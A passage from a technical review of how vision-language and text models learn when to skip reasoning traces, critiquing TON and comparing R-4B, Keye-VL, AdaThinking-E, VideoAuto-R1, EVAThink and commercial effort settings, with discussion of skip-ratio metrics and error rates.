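TON's accuracy gains are harder to attribute to skipping. On AITZ, where the 3B models tied, Wang and colleagues say they fine-tuned the comparison model before applying GRPO, as they did with TON. They describe no such step for the comparison models on CLEVR and GeoQA, where TON was more accurate. Fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on CLEVR from 64.0% to 88.5%, so some of TON's lead there may come from the extra training stage rather than from leaving traces out. A fairer test would fine-tune two copies of the same model on the same examples, one with every trace intact and one with half of them removed, and then apply GRPO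 to both.

On AITZ, the 7B model with TON got 45% of actions right, nearly double the 23% for the 7B model that always reasoned. But that baseline was weak, since the 3B version got 59%, more than the 7B model reached even with TON. The 7B baseline's outputs were also nearly as long as those of the original 7B model. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the larger model did so much worse.

The slides also report a text-only result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using a 1.5B model already trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's traces. GRPO raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 81.4% with an average of 978 tokens of reasoning, and TON raised it to 82.3% with 342. As on AITZ with the 3B model, TON roughly matched a competent comparison model with about a third of the text or less. This is the work's best-supported result. The claim that skipping makes models more accurate is based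 on the comparisons with weaker or differently trained models.

TON's selective traces seem to help. On AITZ's in-domain test, the 3B model trained with TON chose the right type of action as often as the model that always reasoned, and both scored 16 points higher than a model trained with GRPO to answer without traces. But the TON model and the always-reasoning model had both learned from example traces, so their lead may come from that training as well as from the reasoning they wrote during the test.

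Two GeoQA problems show that skipping reasoning can work well, but also that the choice to skip can be poorly matched to how hard a problem looks. In the first, a line from point A touches a circle at B, and the line from A through the centre O meets the far side of the circle at C. The angle at A is 36 degrees, and the task is to find the angle at C. TON left its reasoning block empty and correctly answered 27. The always-reasoning model treated the angle at A as two separate angles, carried the mistake through a long derivation and answered 54.

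The second problem asks for the length of a sloping road that rises 6 units, given that the sine of its angle to the ground is 3/5. One division gives the answer, 10. TON also got 10, but through a long trace that first worked out the horizontal distance and then applied the Pythagorean theorem. The always-reasoning model inverted the ratio of the sides and got 7.5. To a person, the second problem looks at least as easy as the first, yet TON wrote out its reasoning only for the second. Because Wang and colleagues picked these examples, we can't tell from them how often this happens.

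### Tests outside the training data

A model that has learned to skip reasoning might also skip it on unfamiliar questions that need it. To check this, Wang and colleagues trained on AITZ's general tasks and tested on its tasks for Google's apps, web shopping and app installation. With the 3B model, TON scored within one point of the always-reasoning model on all three groups when the whole action had to be right. When only the type of action had to be right, TON scored two points higher on Google's apps and web shopping, and three points lower on app installation.

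The 7B results varied more. TON raised accuracy on whole actions from 15% to 47% on web shopping and from 23% to 55% on installation, but lowered it from 32% to 23% on Google's apps, where it also chose the right type of action less often than the always-reasoning model (62% versus 73%). The weak comparison model inflates the gains, but the loss shows that the average can hide a group of apps on which the selective model does worse.

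For counting, they used Super-CLEVR, which replaces CLEVR's simple solids with vehicles and asks more complicated questions. The original 3B model scored 57.3%. Fine-tuning on CLEVR cut this to 13.2%, even though it had raised accuracy on CLEVR. GRPO scored 51.9% and TON 62.8%. In their experiments with R1-V, Chen and colleagues similarly found that reinforcement learning carried over better to unfamiliar data, while fine-tuning sometimes did better on familiar data. TON uses both, and its reinforcement learning stage evidently undid most of the damage from fine-tuning.

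Part of TON's advantage on Super-CLEVR may come from finishing its answers. One example question asks how many objects are either small green wagons or buses. TON left its reasoning block empty and answered 1. The always-reasoning model's output ran to more than 500 tokens, and the printed version breaks off mid-sentence, while the model is still checking the buses. If the test counted unfinished responses as wrong, a model that skips reasoning would have scored better even if it understood the picture no better.

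### How far the tests can be trusted

The test sets are small. If we treat the two sets of 200 CLEVR answers as independent, TON's five-point lead has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 9 points. On Super-CLEVR, the interval for its lead over GRPO is roughly 1 to 21 points, and its lead over the original model could be zero. These intervals account only for the choice of questions. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can also change its score, and Wang and colleagues don't report any spread across repeated runs. The paper gives the Super-CLEVR test's size as 200 questions, but none of the scores on it corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 200.

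The GeoQA results have a more serious problem. In an appendix to the May 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues say they selected about 1,000 problems for training and tested the model "on this training set". If this is literally true, the GeoQA scores would show how well the model handled problems it had already seen. TON would have had an unfair advantage, because its fine-tuning stage showed it the correct answers, whereas GRPO gave the comparison model only scores for its attempts. A model that remembers an answer also doesn't need a trace, so the correct answer of 27 in the circle problem could have come from memory.

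The code suggests otherwise. Wang and colleagues' repository lists separate downloads for training and for the GeoQA test, which is taken from a dataset called Geo170K. A copy of R1-V's documentation at Ecosyste.ms lists a GeoQA test of 735 problems that require a direct answer, and TON's evaluation may well have used the same test. The repository's instructions don't specify which problems produced the published scores.

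The training curves also suggest that the GeoQA test problems were separate from the training problems. TON and the always-reasoning model earned about the same reward during training on GeoQA, yet their test accuracies differed by 14 points at 3B and 17 at 7B. The gap would probably be smaller if the test had used the training problems. The most likely explanation is that the sentence in the appendix is a mistake, but the evidence is indirect. Until someone reruns the released models on problems known to be new, the GeoQA gains deserve less weight than the others.

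They also look less impressive next to other published results. Wizwand's *Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning on GEOQA-8k (test)*, a leaderboard of published scores, lists Qwen2.5-VL-3B at 39.8% before training and 57.4% after ordinary GRPO. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the same model's score from 36% to 37%, while TON reached 51%. The amount of training data, the test problems and the scoring may all differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that GRPO can do much better on geometry than it did here, and that TON's 14-point lead at 3B might shrink or vanish against a model trained well with GRPO.

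All of these models are small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and date from early 2025. Wang and colleagues left competition mathematics and programming for later work. Wrongly skipping reasoning would hurt a model's performance much more on those tasks than on counting solids.

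## How do other systems decide when to reason?

TON leaves the choice of mode to ordinary GRPO. Thought dropout only ensures that both modes appear often enough for GRPO to compare them. Other systems intervene more. Some control the mode token during training, one reasons only when the model isn't confident in its first answer, and one learns from pairs of videos that show more or less of the relevant event.

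### Trying both modes on every question

Yang, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *R-4B*, built a vision-language model around a language model with 4 billion parameters. They first trained it on 16.4 million examples, about a third of which had reasoning traces. To decide which examples needed a trace, they had a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, attempt each question with a checkable answer eight times. If all eight attempts failed, the example got a trace. Otherwise, it got an empty reasoning block. For open-ended questions, the larger model judged the difficulty.

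The trained model could answer with or without reasoning, but it chose badly between the two. Its average score on six benchmarks of visual mathematics and logic was 42.0% when it never reasoned and 56.1% when it always did. When it chose for itself, it scored only 43.2%, because it skipped reasoning even on hard questions. Yang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of training examples without reasoning traces.

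Their remedy, Bi-mode Policy Optimization, changes how GRPO collects responses. For each question, one marker makes the model reason in half of its responses, and a different marker makes it skip reasoning in the other half. GRPO then scores all the responses as one group. In the formula for S_skip given earlier, the push on the mode token grows with the number of skipping responses times the number of thinking ones. In a group of 16, that product is 64 for an even split and 15 for a split of 15 to 1. The even split also guarantees that every group contains both modes. This method trains the choice itself only if the update covers the forced marker as well as the text after it, which the published objective leaves implicit.

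The model was rewarded only on mathematical questions, but the effects carried over to other tasks. On OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, it averaged 66 tokens and 83.6% accuracy when it chose whether to reason, compared with 394 tokens and 82.6% when made to reason. On MathVista it reasoned far more, using only 12% fewer tokens than when made to reason and scoring 1.7 points lower. Across the six reasoning benchmarks, it scored 57.0% when choosing, 58.1% when always reasoning and 49.9% when never reasoning. Reinforcement learning improved the model's choice of when to reason. It also reduced the accuracy lost by skipping reasoning, because direct answers improved by almost 8 points and reasoned answers by 2.

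### Writing down the reason for the choice

Keye-VL, an 8-billion-parameter model from the video company Kuaishou, learned to write an analysis of a question's complexity before either reasoning or answering directly. According to Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report*, its fine-tuning data included 20,000 examples that begin with such an analysis, written by another model. The analysis is followed by a reasoning trace and an answer if the question is complex, and by a direct answer if it is simple.

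In one example, a user asks Keye-VL for the other leg of a right triangle with a hypotenuse of 5 and a leg of 2. The model writes that this is a straightforward use of the Pythagorean theorem, so the non-thinking mode is more appropriate. It then works through the calculation in its answer anyway and gets √21.

After fine-tuning, the developers applied GRPO with a mix of modes. Large multimodal models scored each response on its final answer and on whether the reasoning was consistent with that answer. The rewards for TON and R-4B, by contrast, do not depend on the content of the reasoning.

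Although Keye-VL gives a readable reason for its choice, letting it choose whether to reason often lowered its accuracy compared with always reasoning. Accuracy fell from 80.7% to 75.2% on MathVista, from 86.3% to 72.5% on ChartQA, a set of questions about charts, and from 59.8% to 40.8% on MathVerse, which tests mathematics with diagrams. *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* describes the decline on most benchmarks as slight, which doesn't fit the 19-point loss on MathVerse. Letting the model choose did improve accuracy on a few perception tests, including a rise from 57.1% to 61.0% on VLMs are Blind, a set of simple visual puzzles.

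### Why a model settles on one mode

Training that rewards only good outcomes can still end in mode collapse, where the model always reasons or never does. Suppose direct answers happen to score slightly better in the first few groups. GRPO then makes the model skip reasoning more often, so direct answering gets more training than reasoning and improves faster, which widens the gap in scores. The preference also spreads, through the shared weights, to questions where reasoning would have helped.

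As the model uses one mode more often, fewer groups contain both. If it skips its reasoning 95% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight responses contain both modes. At 99%, only 8% do. Groups with a single mode provide no evidence that the rarer mode is better, however large its advantage.

The few comparisons left are also noisy. *AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group in which 13 of 15 reasoned responses are right and the only direct response is also right. GRPO would push the model towards skipping reasoning because of that one direct answer.

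Very unequal lengths make this worse. Although dividing each response's contribution by its length can't create a preference for skipping, it can make one hard to reverse. If p is the probability of skipping, the expected push on the mode choice is roughly

push = S_skip × [(1 − p) / L_skip + p / L_think]

where L_skip and L_think are the typical lengths of the two kinds of response. The factors 1 − p and p appear because a mode that already has a high probability has little room to gain more. With lengths of 20 and 400 tokens, the bracket is 0.048 when the model skips 5% of the time and 0.005 when it skips 95% of the time. So for the same difference in accuracy, a model that nearly always thinks can move towards skipping about ten times as fast as a model that nearly always skips can move back.

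Removing the division creates a different problem, because a trace of thousands of tokens then contributes thousands of terms to the update, while a direct answer contributes only a few. The single token that sets the mode has little influence among so many tokens that only continue the reasoning.

Training can push a model towards reasoning too rarely or too often. When Wang, Guan and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to questions about documents, their model soon stopped reasoning altogether, which they attribute to GRPO's division by length. When Yang, Ni and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to their model, R-4B, it drifted towards reasoning. Both models had mostly skipped reasoning beforehand, so the starting point doesn't explain the difference. It probably comes from the questions. R-4B was rewarded on mathematics, where reasoning gave it a large advantage, while many document questions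 only require finding a piece of text.

### Keeping the choice open, then closing it

AdaThinking-E, Wang, Guan and colleagues' method, gives the mode token its own reward. Fine-tuning includes a version with a trace and a version without one for each question, so the data don't suggest which questions need reasoning. During reinforcement learning, the rest of the response earns points for a correct answer and the right format. The mode token's reward depends partly on the entropy of the choice:

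H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures how undecided the model is. It is 1 when the two modes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Leaving out a term that keeps the model from opening with some other token, the reward for choosing mode m is

E_m = w_m × [(1 − α)H + α(1 − H)]

The coefficient α rises from about 0.02 to nearly 1 during training, and in the preferred setting it passes 0.5 after 40% of the steps. The reward is highest for an undecided model early in training and for a decided one later.

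The weight w_m favours the mode with the higher accuracy in the group. If both modes are about equally accurate, it favours skipping, or thinking if both do badly. If both do well but the model already chooses one much more often, it favours that one. This last rule keeps the single direct answer in the 13-out-of-15 example from reversing the choice.

The formula suggests a simpler explanation. The mode token comes before anything that differs between responses, so H is the same for the whole group and can't shift the choice towards either mode. If the software treats the reward as a fixed number, as reinforcement learning usually does, w_m sets the direction of the update and the bracket sets its strength. For a model that is 99% certain of its mode, the bracket is about 0.10 at the start and 0.92 at the end. Chance results early on can therefore do little to complete a collapse, though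 later evidence can still settle which mode the model chooses.

Wang, Guan and colleagues' tests fit this reading. When they rewarded low entropy from the start, the model stopped reasoning, and its accuracy on OCR-Reasoning, a test of reasoning about text in images, fell from 21.6% before reinforcement learning to 18.7%. The gradual change avoided this collapse, but its lead over always reasoning was small. With it, the 7B model scored 26.5% on OCR-Reasoning, compared with 26.1% when made to reason every time and 21.7% when stopped from reasoning. On ChartQA, the corresponding scores were 89.1%, 88.5% and 88.4%.

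The method's rules for ties include a human judgment about when to think, since they favor the mode that uses less compute when accuracy is similar. Wang, Guan and colleagues nevertheless present the method as free of such judgments. Without the rules for ties and strong preferences, the model reasoned on 40% of ChartQA questions instead of 24%, and its accuracy fell by a point.

### Protecting correct traces

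Xu and colleagues address the same problem in text-only models that solve math problems. They start with about 600,000 examples with traces and the same number without, then change two parts of GRPO.

The first change concerns rewards for brevity. Suppose a correct direct answer earns 1.5 points and a correct answer with a trace earns 1. In a group with five correct direct answers and three correct answers with traces, the mean is 1.31, and each trace gets an advantage of −1.29. Training then makes the traces less likely, even though they all led to the right answer.

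Advantage shaping adds a small bonus, δ, to the advantages of correct short responses after GRPO has calculated all the advantages from correctness alone. In the example, the direct answers get δ and the traces get zero. A correct trace can never get a negative advantage, and training now favours skipping reasoning on questions that the model always answers correctly, which it didn't under TON's reward.

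The second change, length-aware gradient regulation, adjusts how much each response counts. The weight on the tokens of response i is proportional to

|o_i|^(−b)

where |o_i| is the response's length and b lies between 0 and 1. At b = 1, the weights favour short responses as in ordinary GRPO, and at b = 0, all tokens count equally. If one response has 500 tokens and another 20,000, each token in the short one counts 40 times as much at b = 1, but only about 4.4 times as much at b = 0.4, the value Xu and colleagues found best. They also multiply the mode token's contribution by ten. Without that boost, the balance between the modes hardly changed during training.

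Xu and colleagues' 7B model scored 92.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 90.6% for a version that always reasoned. Across MATH-500 and two harder tests, it scored 3.6 points higher on average and used 44% fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues describe no reinforcement learning stage for the always-reasoning version, so some of the gain may come from their model's extra training. AdaptThink, an earlier method that they applied to the same fine-tuned model, is a fairer comparison. It matched the always-reasoning version's average accuracy with 40% fewer tokens, and it didn't collapse either.

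### Confidence in a first answer

*VideoAuto-R1* (Liu, Zhuge and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to respond to every question with a short answer, a reasoning trace and then a second answer, without using a mode token. In use, the software stops the model after the first answer if the model's confidence is high enough. Training covers both answers on every question, so neither mode can displace the other during training.

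The reward is a weighted sum:

R = 0.9 R₁ + 1.1 R₂ + R_format + 0.3 R_fallback

R₁ and R₂ score the two answers. R₂ counts for more, so the model gets more reward for correcting a wrong answer than for changing a right one to a wrong one. If the model can't answer right away, it can write "Let's analyze the problem step by step" in place of its first answer, and it gets the fallback bonus if its second answer is correct. For a question that the model will get right after reasoning, guessing first is worth more than the bonus only if the guess has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

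Confidence is the average log probability of the first answer's tokens:

s = (1/L) Σ log p(token)

The software accepts the answer if s is at least log 0.97. A one-token answer such as "B" therefore needs a probability of at least 97%. An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 99%, 99% and 90% averages about 96%, so the model goes on to reason. The fallback phrase always leads to reasoning.

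On VideoMMMU, which tests what a model can learn from educational videos, the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 54.6% with its first answers and 58.7% with its second. With the confidence rule, it scored 58.6% and reasoned on about half the questions. The rule triggered reasoning in 94% of the cases where reasoning would have turned a wrong answer into a right one. It also triggered a lot of reasoning that didn't help. On VideoMME, a general test of video understanding, the model reasoned on 40% of the questions, although its first and second answers were equally accurate at 67.3%.

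Liu, Zhuge and colleagues also trained a comparison model to choose its mode, using a method inspired by AdaptThink. They labelled each training question "think" or "no-think" based on which mode did better over eight attempts, and kept roughly equal numbers of each label. The model still reasoned on only 14% of test questions overall. The table gives its accuracy in each mode and how often it reasoned when it chose for itself.

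| Benchmark | Never thinks | Always thinks | Chooses | Share with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.1 | 1% |
| MVBench | 71.1 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 0% |
| MMVU | 65.3 | 68.0 | 67.2 | 9% |
| VideoMMMU | 55.4 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 31% |
| MVP | 36.5 | 39.3 | 36.8 | 18% |

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues call this mode collapse, but a low share of reasoning isn't always a mistake. On VideoMME and MVBench, this model was more accurate without reasoning traces, so skipping nearly all of them was reasonable. The clearest failure is on MVP, which asks the same question about two similar videos for which the correct answers are opposite. Reasoning raised the model's score there by 2.8 points, but letting the model choose when to reason raised it by only 0.3. Balanced labels were evidently not enough to teach it when to reason, at least on this data.

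### How much the video shows

A model that receives only 32 frames of a long video may miss most of the event that a question is about. In *EVAThink*, Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer directly when the frames show enough and to reason when they show too little. For each question, they pair the original video with an edited version that has the same answer. If the model did badly on the original, they crop the video around the relevant part, which a stronger model has located. If it did fairly well, they splice in an unrelated video. Both versions supply 32 evenly spaced frames, so one version gives the model more relevant evidence than the other.

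They keep a pair only if it meets two requirements, measured over eight attempts in each condition. The model must give at least two more correct direct answers on the dense version than on the sparse one, and reasoning must add at least two correct answers on the sparse version. The second requirement excludes videos in which the evidence is missing altogether, since reasoning can't recover what the frames don't show.

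Training has two stages and needs no prior fine-tuning, because a prompt asks for both kinds of response. The first stage uses the pairs with the largest gaps. A correct answer earns two points more than a wrong one, and the preferred mode (direct for dense, reasoning for sparse) earns one point more than the other. The second stage drops this preference and adds 0.1 points for correct direct answers.

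To prevent collapse, Wu and colleagues reduce the advantage of the first token when it becomes too predictable:

A_first = A − 5 × max(log q − log c, 0)

Here q is the probability of the first token, which indicates the mode, and c is a limit. In the first stage, c is 0.85 for the preferred mode and 0.50 for the other. If q is 0.95, an advantage of +0.378 falls to −0.18 for the preferred mode and −2.83 for the other.

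Without this penalty, every response sampled in training became a direct answer, and the average score on six video benchmarks fell from 65.6% to 64.6%. The objective gives all tokens equal weight, so dividing by length can't be the only cause of mode collapse. A preference for brevity can't be the only cause either, because the first stage has no bonus for short answers.

With 64 frames, the full model scored 65.6% when it chose its mode, 63.3% when it always answered directly and 62.0% when it always reasoned. Among these vision-language systems, this is the clearest case of a model doing better by choosing than by using either mode all the time. On 200 pairs Wu and colleagues held back from training, the model used reasoning for 22% of the dense versions and 83% of the sparse ones. However, every dense version in that test was a crop and every sparse one was the full original, so the model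 could have responded to the length of the clip or the time between frames instead of the amount of evidence.

Wu and colleagues also retested VideoAuto-R1 with 32 frames at a fixed resolution. The version built on Qwen3-VL averaged 61.8%, slightly below Qwen3-VL's own 62.9%. In its developers' tests, which allowed up to 2,048 frames, it had beaten Qwen3-VL on four of six benchmarks. The confidence rule may be less useful when the model receives few frames.

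### What each design needs, and what it leaves to inspect

The scores in this table show how each system compares with its own fixed modes. They can't rank the systems, because the tests differ.

| System | What training needs | Test | Never | Always | Chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R-4B* | Difficulty labels from a larger model | Six reasoning benchmarks | 49.9 | 58.1 | 57.0 |
| Keye-VL | Another model's analyses of difficulty | MathVista | not given | 80.7 | 75.2 |
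| *AdaThinking-E* | A trace and a direct answer for each question | OCR-Reasoning | 21.7 | 26.1 | 26.5 |
| *VideoAuto-R1* | Two answers in every training response | VideoMMMU | 54.6 | 58.7 | 58.6 |
| *EVAThink* | Paired videos with the evidence located | Six video benchmarks | 63.3 | 62.0 | 65.6 |

VideoAuto-R1 leaves the clearest record of its decision. Anyone who stores the first answer's token probabilities can recalculate the confidence and check it against the threshold. If the model went on to reason, they can check whether its second answer differed from the first. They can also let the model continue after a response that stopped at the first answer, and see what it would have written. These checks show why the software ended the response, but not why the model was confident.

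An observer who can run R-4B, AdaThinking-E or EVAThink can read the probability of each mode. If the probability of skipping is 0.9, the observer can tell that the choice was firm, but not what in the image led to it. With EVAThink's paired videos, the observer can investigate this by changing how much of the evidence is visible and checking whether the mode changes.

Of these systems, only Keye-VL records its decision in words, in an analysis it writes even when it skips the reasoning trace. The model chooses a mode after writing the analysis, so the analysis may well influence the choice. But the model learned to write these analyses by imitating another model's assessments, and the Keye-VL report describes no test of whether changing the analysis changes the choice. The analysis might be accurate, or it might be a plausible remark accompanying a choice the model would have made anyway.

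### How commercial models choose

Commercial systems usually determine when to reason by combining a setting with the model's own choice. Names and defaults change often, so the details below apply to the versions named.

Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model judges how complex each request is and decides whether and how long to think. Developers can set an effort level of low, medium, high or max. At the default, high, the model almost always thinks, while at lower levels it may skip thinking on simpler problems. Effort also affects the length of answers and the number of calls to outside tools. Developers can also make thinking more or less frequent through prompt instructions.

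Developers who use OpenAI's programming interface can set the reasoning effort. For GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, the levels ran from "none", the default, to "high", and later models added a higher one. The model still varies how much it writes within a level. In ChatGPT, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router. The company said it had trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether answers were correct.

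Developers can give Google's Gemini 2.5 models a thinking budget in tokens or let the model adjust the amount to the request. They can set the budget to zero for 2.5 Flash but not for 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 replaced the budget with thinking levels, which Google describes as relative allowances rather than exact limits. Even the lowest level for Gemini 3 Flash, "minimal", doesn't guarantee that the model won't think.

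This documentation describes what the controls do, but not how the models learned to respond to them. The companies haven't published the training rewards, so outsiders can't tell whether training favoured short responses, compared both modes on the same question or included any safeguard against mode collapse. They also don't give developers a mode probability or confidence score that would explain why a particular request got no reasoning. To interpret a missing trace, a developer needs at least a record of the model version and effort setting, since either can change how often the model thinks.

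## How is skipping measured, and what does a skip ratio show?

The skip ratio is the share of a model's responses whose reasoning block is empty, and the thinking ratio is one minus that. These ratios measure only how often a model reasons. A model can reach almost any ratio while skipping on the wrong inputs, so a change in the ratio is not enough to show that the model has learned when to reason, though developers often cite it as evidence.

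### Counting skips

A program can count skips in TON and R-4B by looking for empty think tags. AdaThinking-E begins each response with one of two mode tokens, so the program only needs to check that token. In VideoAuto-R1, a skip is a response that the software stopped after a confident first answer. The skip ratio therefore depends on the confidence threshold as well as the model.

A counting rule that suits one system can fail on another. In *AdaptR1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only model that answers questions by searching for information. The model skips its reasoning by writing a short fixed phrase between the think tags, so counting empty blocks would miss every skip. On three datasets where it skipped at every step, it still averaged ten tokens of "thinking".

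A length threshold would catch those skips. It might also work for the model in *Learning to Think Fast and Slow for Visual Language Models* (2025), whose fast responses average fewer than 50 tokens. But when direct answers are long, length is a poor guide to which mode the model used. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), the text-only model Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on competition mathematics with thinking switched off. A length rule would count most of those responses as thinking, although an empty-block rule would count them as skips.

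### TON's curves

Wang and colleagues plot TON's skip ratio over the responses the model samples at each training step, which isn't the same as the ratio on a test set, where the software always picks the most likely token. If the model gave the empty block a probability of 60% on every question, it would skip about 60% of the time in training and always in testing. Even at 40%, it could skip every test question, because the remaining 60% may be spread over many possible first words of a trace, each less likely than the empty block.

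The skip ratio rose during training on CLEVR, GeoQA and AITZ, and so did the reward. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model gradually learns to skip unnecessary reasoning. But both would also rise if training improved the answers and increased skipping for separate reasons. In the dropout comparison, runs with different skip ratios earned similar rewards, which also suggests that skipping and reward are loosely connected.

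*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) trained text-only models with reinforcement learning that compares answers with and without reasoning on each question. On MATH-500, the 7B model skipped reasoning more often as training went on, while the 1.5B model skipped it less often. Both ended up more accurate on average across the paper's tests than before reinforcement learning, so a rising skip ratio does not by itself show progress.

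On GeoQA, the traces that TON still wrote were about as long as the always-reasoning model's, which allows a rough estimate of TON's skip ratio at the end of training:

skip ratio ≈ (L_think − L_avg) / (L_think − L_skip)

L_avg is TON's average output length, and L_think and L_skip are the typical lengths with and without a reasoning trace. If we take L_think from the always-reasoning model and set L_skip to 15 tokens, as in the geometry example on the slides, the skip ratio is about 68% for the 3B model and 91% for the 7B model.

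Wang and colleagues see the unchanged length as evidence that the model remains diligent when it needs deeper reasoning. But if TON skipped mainly the easy questions, the traces it still wrote would be for harder ones and should be longer than the always-reasoning model's average. Either the traces became shorter for questions of the same difficulty, or the choice to skip had little to do with how long a trace the question needed. Plotting trace length against difficulty would help show which explanation is right.

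### Published ratios beside accuracy

Wang, Guan and colleagues ran AdaThinking-E and two other adaptive models on the same tests. CharXiv contains both reasoning questions and purely descriptive questions about scientific charts. All numbers are percentages.

| Test | Model | Thinking ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CharXiv, reasoning | AdaThinking-E | 27 | 56.7 |
| CharXiv, reasoning | R-4B | 82 | 56.8 |
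| CharXiv, descriptive | AdaThinking-E | 11 | 83.5 |
| CharXiv, descriptive | R-4B | 45 | 82.9 |
| OCR-Reasoning | AdaThinking-E | 62 | 26.5 |
| OCR-Reasoning | R-4B | 33 | 22.2 |
| OCR-Reasoning | Keye-VL | 38 | 22.6 |

On the CharXiv reasoning questions, AdaThinking-E matched R-4B's score with a third as many reasoning traces. But reasoning barely improved AdaThinking-E's score there, from 55.2% when it was prevented from reasoning to 56.2% when it was made to reason every time. When reasoning helps this little, a model can have a low thinking ratio without losing much accuracy, even if it isn't good at choosing when to reason.

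Wang, Guan and colleagues attribute the lower scores of R-4B and Keye-VL on OCR-Reasoning to skipping reasoning too often. This is plausible, since AdaThinking-E also scored lower there without reasoning traces. However, they give forced-mode results only for their own model, so R-4B might have scored about 22% even if it had reasoned on every question. They also added to every question an instruction to answer with a single word or phrase, which may have affected how often each model reasoned.

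Skip ratio and accuracy can be only weakly related, so a model's accuracy may not indicate how often it reasons. On ChartQA, one variant of AdaThinking-E reasoned on 3.4% of questions and scored 88.4%. Another, trained to stay undecided between reasoning and answering directly, reasoned on 75.6% and scored 88.1%.

Reported ratios also need checking. Liu, Zhuge and colleagues give VideoAuto-R1 a thinking ratio of 28% on MMVU, a test of expert-level video questions, in their main results, but 39% in two later comparisons. The accuracy is 69.7% in all three.

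AdaptR1's skip ratio counts reasoning steps, not questions. The model alternates between reasoning and searching, and may skip the reasoning at any step. On Musique, a set of questions that require several facts, it skipped reasoning at 13.02% of steps before training and 50.67% afterwards. Its F1 score, which measures how far the words of an answer overlap with the reference, rose from 8.41 to 53.42 out of 100. Most of that gain came from learning the task, since Graph-R1, a comparison model that Wang, Lu and colleagues trained on the same data without a reward for skipping, scored 48.33. AdaptR1's five-point lead over Graph-R1 was measured on only 128 questions.

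The average of about 50% also combines very different rates for each step. The trained model skipped the first step on every Musique question and the second step on none. It skipped the third step 84% of the time and the fourth 20%. For at least the first two steps, the model followed a fixed routine rather than responding to the question. On three other datasets, it skipped every step and scored slightly higher than Graph-R1. Skipping did no harm there, but the model wasn't choosing when to skip.

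### Two models with the same ratio

Suppose a test has 100 inputs, and 40 of them need a reasoning trace, meaning that a trace clearly raises a model's chance of being right. Model A skips the trace on 50 of the 60 inputs that don't need one and on none of the 40 that do. Model B skips it on 30 of the 60 and 20 of the 40.

| Model | Skip ratio | Needless thinking | Missed thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
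| A | 50% | 10 of 60 (17%) | 0 of 40 (0%) |
| B | 50% | 30 of 60 (50%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Needless thinking is the share of inputs that get a trace without needing one, and missed thinking is the share that need a trace but don't get one. Needless thinking mostly wastes tokens and time, while missed thinking reduces accuracy. Both models have the same skip ratio, but only B skips inputs that need reasoning, and it does so as often as if it had decided by coin toss. If each model errs only when it skips a trace it needed, A answers all 100 inputs correctly and B answers 80 correctly.

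The ratio can't separate the two models because it combines three unknown quantities:

skip ratio = (1 − q)(1 − f) + q·m

Here q is the share of inputs that need reasoning, f is the rate of needless thinking and m is the rate of missed thinking. Even if we know q is 40%, a skip ratio of 50% is compatible with any m from 0 to 100%, with f rising from 17% to 83% as m increases.

### Measuring the two error rates

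*AdaptMMBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for a related choice, in which vision-language models decide whether to reason in text alone or use visual tools, such as zooming in on part of an image. The researchers first ran each model without tools and counted any question it failed as requiring a tool for that model. They then let the model choose whether to use tools.

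Their counts include two real models much like A and B. Qwen3-VL's 8B and 235B versions used no tools on 45% and 44% of the questions. Yet the 8B version used none on 42% of the questions it had failed without tools, compared with 24% for the 235B version. GPT-5 had a missed-tool rate of 9%, but it used tools on 51% of the questions it could answer without them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the two rates were 6% and 70%.

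Zhang and colleagues combine the counts into the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of questions where the model used a tool that the question required, and TN is the number where it correctly used none. FP is the number where it used a tool unnecessarily, and FN is the number where it failed to use one it needed. A model that always chooses correctly scores 1, and one whose choices are unrelated to need scores 0. The same formula, applied to thinking instead of tools, gives 0.82 for model A and 0 for model B. GPT-5 scored 0.41, and the two Qwen models scored 0.06 and 0.26.

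The coefficient is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. DeepEyes used tools on every question and Thyme almost never did, yet they scored 0.00 and 0.01. The labels are also imperfect, because a question the model fails without tools counts as requiring one even if the model would also fail with it. In some of the "missed" cases, a tool may therefore not have helped.

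For written reasoning, a better test runs every input with reasoning forced on, with it forced off, and with the model free to choose. Running the same inputs in both forced modes is practical even for commercial models. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) did this for 25 model configurations, including versions of Claude and GPT, on the same 2,415 prompts, changing only the reasoning control. The forced runs should use the format that the model produces when it chooses for itself, because the way a trace is suppressed can change accuracy.

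Labeling an input as needing a trace or not takes more than one run in each mode. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, with or without a trace. If it is run once in each mode, there is a 21% chance that only the response with the trace is right, which would wrongly mark the question as needing one. Running it eight times in each mode and requiring at least four more correct answers with traces than without reduces the chance of this error to about 3%, but this stricter rule also misses smaller benefits.

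Averages over many inputs are steadier, but they still need intervals. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* ran twelve models five times in each mode. Thinking lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points on judging whether a silhouette is symmetrical, with a 95% interval from a 6.3-point loss to a 0.5-point gain.

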